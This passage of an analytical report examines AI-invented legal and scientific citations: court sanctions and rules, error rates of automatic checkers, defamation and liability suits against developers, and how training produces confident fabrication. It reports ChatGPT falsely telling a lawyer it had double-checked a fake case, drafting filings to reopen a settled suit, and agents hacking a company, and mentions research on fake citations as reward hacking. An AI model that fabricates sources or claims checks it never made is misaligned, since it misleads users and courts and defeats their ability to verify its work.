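Penalties also deter less as models improve. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 invented only one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited from memory. Citing American cases may be harder, but suppose a model puts a false citation in one brief in 100. Even if every false citation led to a $1,000 fine, the expected fine would be $10 per brief, far less than the cost of the hour of checking. The few remaining fabrications are therefore easier to prevent by making checks quicker than by raising fines.

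Scientists have so far faced little risk of a penalty. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged. arXiv's one-year ban is much harsher, but Richardson warned in Times Higher Education that authors will have little incentive to change if arXiv enforces it selectively.

### What rising case counts leave open

The number of documented cases of fabrication depends on how many people draft with AI, how often they file something false, and how often a court notices. Penalties could have halved how often people file something false, and the number of cases would still have climbed if the other two had grown enough. The increase therefore doesn't show that sanctions, warnings and more than 300 standing orders on AI have failed, although it does according to a National Law Review article.

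The models changed as well. Liu and colleagues measured hallucination rates of around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. The slowdown in Charlotin's count during 2026 is just as ambiguous, since he credits it mostly to better models.

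To separate these explanations, researchers would need to draw a random sample of filings each year and check every citation in the same way. This would give the true rate of fabrication, and comparing it with court rulings would show how many fabrications the courts miss. Researchers could also compare states that changed their rules with states that did not. Better models become available everywhere at about the same time, so a drop in only one state would suggest that its rule caused the drop.

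Self-reports are a poor measure of whether people check references. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 86.7% of respondents said they verify references, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices.

### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined the American lawyers in Charlotin's database. She downloaded the data on October 9, 2025 and kept 114 cases, decided from June 2023 onward, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. She left out 160 cases involving people without lawyers, as well as cases about expert witnesses.

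The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. It was some version of ChatGPT in 18 of them and a Westlaw product in six.

This doesn't prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small practices, and she had no figures on how many briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also have more staff to catch false citations before filing.

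Her explanation is that lawyers in small practices lack time and support, and that heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives take up their attention. If she is right, a larger fine gives an overworked lawyer more reason to check but no more time to do it. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer who appeared in four within 30 days. They may have filed the later briefs before any court had ruled on the first, so these repeats don't necessarily show that deterrence failed.

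### Rules that require checking or disclosure

Under a Florida rule that took effect on June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court filing, including a person without a lawyer, promises that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida added this requirement in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case SC2026-0673. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal, after giving the signer a hearing.

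Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, but a lawyer who cites a fake case breaks Florida's new promise even if they were careful. Florida signers also promise that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification. It is strict but workable, because it is usually easy to check whether a case exists, and judges can choose not to impose sanctions.

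On the same day, Florida's chief justice barred the state's lower courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or to sign separate certificates of accuracy. Several courts had adopted orders of this kind, each with different requirements. The courts can still warn people about AI and sanctions.

Other courts have tied their rules to the use of AI. Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify any AI-generated citations, legal authorities and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). Connecticut's rule covers evidence, which Florida's new promise does not. But filers can escape an AI rule by denying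 that they used AI, and a court that doubts them may struggle to prove otherwise. Florida's promise avoids this problem because it applies to fake cases from any source.

Disclosure orders are weaker. The federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. Ryan Walter, in the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), argues that such orders add almost nothing to Rule 11, because a lawyer reckless enough to violate that rule is unlikely to be deterred by a second certification, and the court discovers the violation only after the filing. This argument is persuasive for lawyers, but for someone like Harber, a form explaining that chatbots invent cases might be the first warning they get. A court can give that warning without requiring disclosure.

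Walter would instead make lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite, and have the filing system reject any citation without one. He thinks an invented case could never pass because it has no text. But LoDuca gave the court in *Mata* text for several invented decisions, including Varghese, since ChatGPT could write the opinions as well as the citations, so the system would have to match each copy with an official source. The other National Law Review article proposes a similar check, a link from each citation to an authoritative source. Neither method would have stopped Howe's brief in *Farris*, which misquoted and misdescribed real cases.

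### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Conferences have gone further than most courts by checking references with software. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, checked its 2026 submissions this way and reported a "significant false positive rate". For example, the software flagged references to real papers when authors had translated foreign titles into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission. The conference rejected submissions with confirmed hallucinations, and authors could appeal.

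ACL, a conference on language processing, ran its 2026 check on the final versions of accepted papers. Experts confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 of them, and the conference rejected those papers after reviewers had done their work. Denny and colleagues recommend sending authors the results of such checks before peer review. This would prevent more false references from being published, though authors who can correct them without penalty may leave all the checking to the conference.

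Human review is essential because hallucinated references are rare. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on real and hallucinated references and considered a hypothetical conference where 2% of references are hallucinated. The table applies the checkers' error rates to 1,000 references, 20 hallucinated and 980 real.

| Checker | Hallucinated references caught | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
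|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Kim and colleagues' own tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The last row probably overstates the tool's performance, because the researchers developed the tool alongside the test. Newer models may do better than these. But 2% is a high rate of hallucination, and at the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, only about one in 28 of Gemini's flags would be right.

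GPT-5.1 flagged so many sound references partly because it tended to reject a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. Kim and colleagues write that a flag from any verifier is "an accusation against a named author", and they suggest flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if its details conflict with a record. Without database searches, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% for older papers. Authors who cite recent work are therefore more likely to be wrongly suspected.

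*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracts an accusation of fabrication from an earlier version of the study, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter rechecked the 939 flagged references and found that none were fabricated. The papers did contain 13 fabricated references, but nine of those were in papers from which the original software had failed to extract any citations. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors, and an automatic comparison of author names caught only two of those.

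Checking legal briefs is harder because a checker must also compare quotations and arguments with the decisions. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added model-written summaries of decisions. GPT-5, working with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers.

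Even a perfect check of whether sources exist would miss misdescribed papers and invented data. A clean result could do harm if reviewers take it to mean that somebody has read the sources.

### The cost to people without lawyers

Checking citations is hardest for people who represent themselves. The federal courts' document system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. The free database CourtListener is large but incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that were not found there, and the weaker model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. A person without a subscription could easily make the same mistake and delete a genuine citation, or give up checking and file an invented one.

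Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly every court decision since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues fear that if American courts keep raising penalties without offering anything similar, people may stop using AI even where it would help them present a good case.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing, and give people without lawyers instructions and simple tools for verifying citations. Screening would make detection much more certain, which did more than a large fine in the earlier example. But because there are so many false alarms, the court should respond to a flag by asking for a copy of the case rather than rejecting the filing.

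### Invented cases inside real opinions

Someone who looks up every citation can still come across a fake case, because judges name invented cases in decisions penalizing the lawyers who cited them. Westlaw and Lexis replaced the text of the fake Varghese opinion with an image. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw now puts a note above decisions that discuss such citations. The note states that AI tools used by a party or lawyer probably generated them and that links are unavailable. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a pink warning triangle and planned to explain what was wrong with each citation.

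Removing the links matters because an invented case often has the volume and page number of a real one. Lexis and Westlaw have both occasionally linked a fake name to the real decision at that location, which makes the fake look genuine. By June 5, Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. Only one court besides Castel's had cited Varghese, and it did so to describe the danger of hallucinated cases.

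These warnings depend on someone recognizing the fake. If a judge relies on an invented case without noticing, as in the trial court order that Patrice reported, nothing prompts the databases to mark it, and the next lawyer can find it cited in a genuine ruling.

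## What developers owe to users and to the people harmed

In *Mata*, the court penalized two lawyers and their firm. OpenAI, whose model had written the invented opinions, was not a party to the case and paid nothing. That is the usual result, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI did anything wrong, because a court that sanctions a signer considers only whether the signer did enough.

### The tool argument and the foreseeability argument

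Developers who deny responsibility for fabricated claims argue roughly as follows:

1. A language model is a general-purpose tool. The user decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.
2. The developer warns users that answers may be false.
3. The person who signs a document can check it before anyone relies on it.
4. Someone who had a warning and could have prevented the harm should answer for it.
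5. So the signer should answer for a fabricated claim, and the developer should not.

Their critics argue from what developers know:

1. Developers know that models invent sources and that people use them for legal and scientific writing.
2. Many users predictably won't check, even after a warning.
3. A developer can reduce the risk for every user at once.
4. Anyone who can foresee a harm and reduce it at reasonable cost should do so.
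5. So developers should take reasonable steps against invention, whatever the signer also owes.

The tool argument works only if a single party has to bear all the responsibility. The law often divides it, for example between a speeding driver and the manufacturer that sold the car with faulty brakes. The foreseeability argument is also weakened by the vagueness of "reasonable steps". Training and search tools reduce fabrication but don't eliminate it, and a model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would withhold many correct answers. The foreseeability argument therefore supports a duty of care, but not a guarantee that models will never fabricate claims.

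Two lawyers at Brown Rudnick also make an argument about fairness in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). They write that lawyers who give reckless advice face malpractice suits, sanctions and disbarment, while the companies behind chatbots have faced none of these. That is true, but it shows only that existing penalties don't reach developers. Whether they should be extended to developers depends largely on the second premise, that users won't check.

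### Whether people check

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who could use GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting. All of them had the materials they needed to notice GPT-4's mistake.

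People check more when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2023) studied 731 people who solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong suggestion easy to spot, but not when checking the explanation was about as much work as solving the maze. Linking each citation to the cited decision would similarly replace a separate search with one click.

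The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, people accepted some wrong answers.

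A disclaimer at the foot of the page probably does less than either, because it looks the same whether the case above it is real or invented. A user who reads it learns that some answers are false but not which ones to check.

The people in these experiments had less to lose than a lawyer who faces a fine or a suspension. But Reeves knew the risk and the penalties and still pasted in ChatGPT's citations without checking them. Most professionals can check a model's claims, but developers can't rely on them to do it.

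#### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, pilots who were used to automated flight had about four minutes to work out what was wrong.

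Most lawyers who sign a brief have far more control than those pilots. They can take another hour, or leave out a case they haven't read. Elish's idea fits Harber better, since she didn't know that free databases of judgments existed. It also partly fits Doell, the junior associate among the signers in *Lexos*. It would fit many more professionals if employers expected drafts as fast as a chatbot writes them and left no time to check them.

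### Defamation

A person can sue for defamation if a model generates a false accusation against them. In the United States, they generally have to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at least negligent about its truth, and damaged their reputation. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

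#### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link he had given, then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling its money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

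Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew.
- Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and Cason held that releasing a model known to make mistakes was not negligent in itself.
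- He had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

The ruling protects developers less than it first seems to. The first ground depends on the reader having had good reason for doubt, and the third on the falsehood having reached no one else. A court could decide the second differently if a plaintiff brought an expert to explain which precautions other developers take and what they cost.

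#### Wolf River Electric and later cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case on all three points. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. The customers apparently believed the claim and acted on it. A local contractor is also less likely than a radio host to count as a public figure.

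Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and has put its losses at more than $24 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge found that it had acted too late and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). In July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. That suit can continue, but Starbuck has not yet proved his claims.

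In 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that the summaries were an independent answer, not a list of search results. It also rejected Google's argument that users can verify the summaries, noting that the cited sources did not support the accusations (*Google found responsible for AI generated search results*). Google planned to appeal.

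The Munich publishers had sent Google a formal warning, but a later search still returned much the same accusations. A developer cannot foresee every falsehood about every company, but it does know about a particular falsehood once someone has specifically complained about it.

Defamation law will rarely help with invented references, because most of them damage nobody's reputation. A fake paper usually credits a scholar with work rather than accusing them of anything. Mata could not have sued for defamation over the fake Varghese opinion either, because it was not about him.

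### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, over court filings it had to answer as the opposing party. The suit is the best-known of its kind against a developer, and no court has yet tested the insurer's account.

#### The settled claim

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. The insurer approved her claim in 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement, released Nippon from all claims connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice.

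A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case because of errors and omissions. He replied that this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. The motion it drafted argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

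A judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre had just sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case.

#### The filings and the invented case

Nippon attributes 87 filings to ChatGPT. In the first case, it lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements filed after the motion to reopen. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both of the second case's lists and is counted once in the total. Bloomberg Government's figure of 74 leaves out the requests for judicial notice.

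One request cited Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, supposedly a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. That page belongs to a Tennessee case about unpaid overtime. When Nippon asked ChatGPT if it was familiar with Carr v. Gateway, the answer was yes, with the same page and year. This citation, too, was partly real. The Illinois Supreme Court's 2011 decision in Carr v. Gateway was also about arbitration and appears in volume 944 of a different series of reports.

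Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, but very little of that can be attributed to the invented case. Most of the money went to answering so many filings, and Nippon would have spent almost as much if every citation had been real. Nippon's case is therefore only partly a test of who pays for fabrication.

#### What Nippon has to prove

Nippon wants its $300,000 back, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that OpenAI stop practicing law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

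- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of a valid settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it without justification, and that the breach caused a loss.
- **Abuse of process.** It must show that Dela Torre had an ulterior purpose and used the courts improperly. It argues that OpenAI is liable for helping her.
- **Practicing law without a license.** Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients".

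OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI added that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

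Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarizes Nippon's argument that a company is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cited legal scholars who argue that AI agents show persistence and strategy, which the law treats as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answered that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

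OpenAI has the better argument on intent. Dela Torre wanted to reopen her case before she asked ChatGPT anything about it, so it is hard to say that ChatGPT induced her to. Monitoring software that processes millions of chats doesn't give a company knowledge of one user's settlement in any ordinary sense. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?*, also sees the intent requirement as a problem for Nippon.

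#### Whether ChatGPT practiced law

The claim about practicing law avoids the problem of intent. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying a Minnesota malpractice case's test of whether a reasonable person would rely on the advice. ChatGPT went beyond giving general information when it assessed Dela Torre's situation and drafted her papers.

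Nippon sued under an Illinois statute from the 1800s that bars unlicensed *persons* from practicing law. A second statute, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit and notes that Nippon did not use it.

The claim that ChatGPT practiced law is also poorly suited to addressing fabrication, because it doesn't depend on whether the advice was true. It would apply equally if the South Carolina decision had been real. A broad ruling for Nippon could take help away from people who can't afford a lawyer and leave the remaining answers no more accurate.

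Nippon points out that OpenAI did not prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, but this is weak evidence of fault. Federal evidence rules generally don't let a plaintiff use a later precaution to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. A ban in the terms of use also achieves little if the model still drafts a motion for anyone who asks.

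The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. In the latest filing that Kalish describes, Nippon cited OpenAI's own report of its AI agents hacking another company. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT a word predictor. But the agents' behavior is little evidence of what OpenAI intended when Dela Torre used ChatGPT in early 2025.

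### Defective design and failure to warn

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, Zeller argues that the important question in the case is whether a company is responsible for harm its product foreseeably caused through a user's actions. Product liability law addresses that question directly. Nippon mentioned product liability in its reply but did not include a product liability claim in its complaint.

To show that a design is defective, plaintiffs in many American states must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A citation feature that searches a database before it displays a case might qualify as such an alternative. To win on failure to warn, plaintiffs must show that the maker omitted a reasonable warning and that the warning would have made a difference. Courts often hold that a warning can't replace a reasonably available safer design, so a disclaimer wouldn't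 automatically protect a developer.

A plaintiff must also persuade the court that the false text counts as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A legal research product is more like a chart than an encyclopedia, since customers buy it to locate things. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

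Most people harmed by a false citation would still recover nothing, because American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as Nippon's legal fees or a rejected grant. A Florida pastor's suit doesn't have this problem, because he alleges a physical injury. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he delayed treatment because of ChatGPT's medical advice until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

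Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, used the model in their work. This is close to the tool argument, except that developers would have to publish information about the model's capabilities and limits to qualify. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would do more for someone like Nippon.

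### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer can't use its terms of service to escape liability to the person harmed.

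None of this is likely to help someone who loses a case or a grant. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. A university that loses a grant isn't covered, because only natural persons can claim.

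Product liability law may not cover false text, even when it leads to an injury. According to the preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false answer is like the column, but an injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the answer.

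If a model invents a clinical trial and a doctor who trusts it gives a patient a harmful dose, the patient could bring a claim under the directive. A researcher who lost a grant because of the same invented trial would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

### Misleading claims about accuracy

Regulators can act against a company that misleads customers about its product without proving that the product is defective. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate.

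Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty in the September 2024 settlement. It agreed that for five years it would explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its advertising, and would tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

The duty to explain is useful because nobody can assess a rate of "severe" hallucinations without knowing which errors count as severe and how many summaries the company checked. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

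The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used similar powers against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

In 2023 the FTC also asked OpenAI for information about false statements its models made about real people. Its 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has less to do with false output. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

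### From the signer's duties to the developer's

Several reasons courts give for penalizing signers also apply to developers. Lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry because invented cases are a known risk and checking takes little effort. Developers know about this risk too, so they should measure how often their models invent sources and take easy precautions, such as marking any citation the system couldn't match to a source.

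Lawyers get into more trouble if they stand by a fake case after an opponent has reported it. A developer that learns of a specific false accusation, as Google did from the Munich publishers, should likewise act on it.

Courts often punish false explanations more harshly than the original error. This supports a duty for developers to prevent models from reporting checks they didn't make. ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that it had double-checked Varghese was worse than an ordinary wrong answer because it interfered with the user's ability to check, which the tool argument depends on.

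The courts' decisions don't support making a developer guarantee every citation. People who sign a court document are responsible for it because they promised the court that they had looked into it. A developer has made no such promise and never sees the final version. Developers also shouldn't have to reimburse lawyers for their fines, because lawyers would then have less reason to read what they sign.

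The people harmed have a better claim against the developer than the signer does. Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms and could not have checked Dela Torre's filings before she submitted them. Wolf River had no way to add a warning to Google's answer. A disclaimer is a poor response to people who never had the chance to read it, though it may be a fair one to a professional who ignored it.

### Vendors who advertise reliable research

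Vendors of legal research tools should owe more than developers of general-purpose models do. They choose a narrow task, charge professionals for it, and often own databases they could use to catch invented cases. Magesh and colleagues, who tested such tools, noted that LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Such a promise can be literally true if every link opens a real decision, even when the answer misstates the holding. But a buyer would reasonably take it to mean that the answer describes the decision accurately, and Howe's brief shows how real cases can mislead a court.

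There is evidence that vendors can build tools that hallucinate less than a general model. Schwarcz, Manning, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students six legal tasks. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model without a legal database, produced more hallucinations than those who worked without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, produced about as many as those without AI. Both tools improved the quality of most of the students' work. A result like this would help a plaintiff who has to show that a safer design was available.

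A lawyer can be fully responsible to the court and still have a fair complaint against a vendor. If a company advertises verified quotations and its product makes quotations up, the customer has not received what they paid for, whether or not they should also have checked. The vendor's contract may cap what the customer can recover. An opponent who had to show that the quotations were fabricated has no contract with the vendor and would have to seek costs from the lawyer.

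The distinction between developers and vendors is also becoming less clear. *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (Brown, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic released a dozen plug-ins for particular areas of legal practice, along with connections to popular legal software. A developer that sells its model to lawyers as a research product is acting as a vendor, so it has a much weaker defense in claiming that the model is a general-purpose tool.

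## Why training produces confident invention

Knowing why language models invent sources helps in deciding how much to expect of their developers. Researchers disagree about how much of this invention is due to facts that follow no pattern and how much to tests that reward guessing.

### What confident fabrication is

A confident fabrication is a false, specific claim that a model states without a matching signal of doubt. A signal matches if it gets stronger as the answer gets less likely to be right, so a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't qualify. ChatGPT's citation for Varghese, for example, gave the parties, volume and page with no hint that any of them might be wrong. If ChatGPT had replied that an appeals court might have dealt with the point but that it couldn't name a case, Schwartz would have had no citation to copy.

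This definition covers only what the model writes. Words like "lying" also imply that the model believes its claim is false and intends to deceive, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training pushes models toward fake citations, but does not claim that the models deceive anyone, because the experiments could not have shown it.

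Wrong belief doesn't explain these inventions well either, because someone who holds a wrong belief should give the same wrong answer each time. Researchers at OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season. Some false answers, such as popular misconceptions that appear many times in the training text, do resemble wrong beliefs.

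A closer description is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. But the evidence best supports the view that current models are weakly sensitive to truth, though often not enough to stop a false answer. They decline to answer more often when the instructions penalize errors, and their internal activity partly distinguishes questions they can answer from questions they can't.

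### Writing is harder than classifying

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the later version of OpenAI's analysis, published in *Nature*. It starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the post-training that turns it into an assistant. It proves that such a model will generally make errors even if its training text contains none.

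Their proof compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a statement is valid. The task is a quiz in which half the items are valid statements of the kind found in the training text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any base model can classify these items because it assigns a probability to every possible text. An item is marked "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

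If the model marks a false statement as valid, it has given that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it marks a true statement as an error, it has given the truth too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to false statements. Kalai and colleagues add up both kinds of mistake to get a lower bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

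V is the number of valid responses, so V/E is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model assigns a probability above 1/E to its own writing and how often it does so to real text. Training a model to predict text pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

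A birthday shows how the bound works. Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error, including the true one. It gets all the valid items wrong and all the errors right, for an error rate of 0.5 on the quiz. With one valid answer and δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, also about 99.7%.

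### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the facts missing from a huge body of text, but their number can be estimated. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

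Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be predicted from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts the model never saw. The errors aren't necessarily in the facts it saw once, since it may have memorized those. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text mentions every capital many times.

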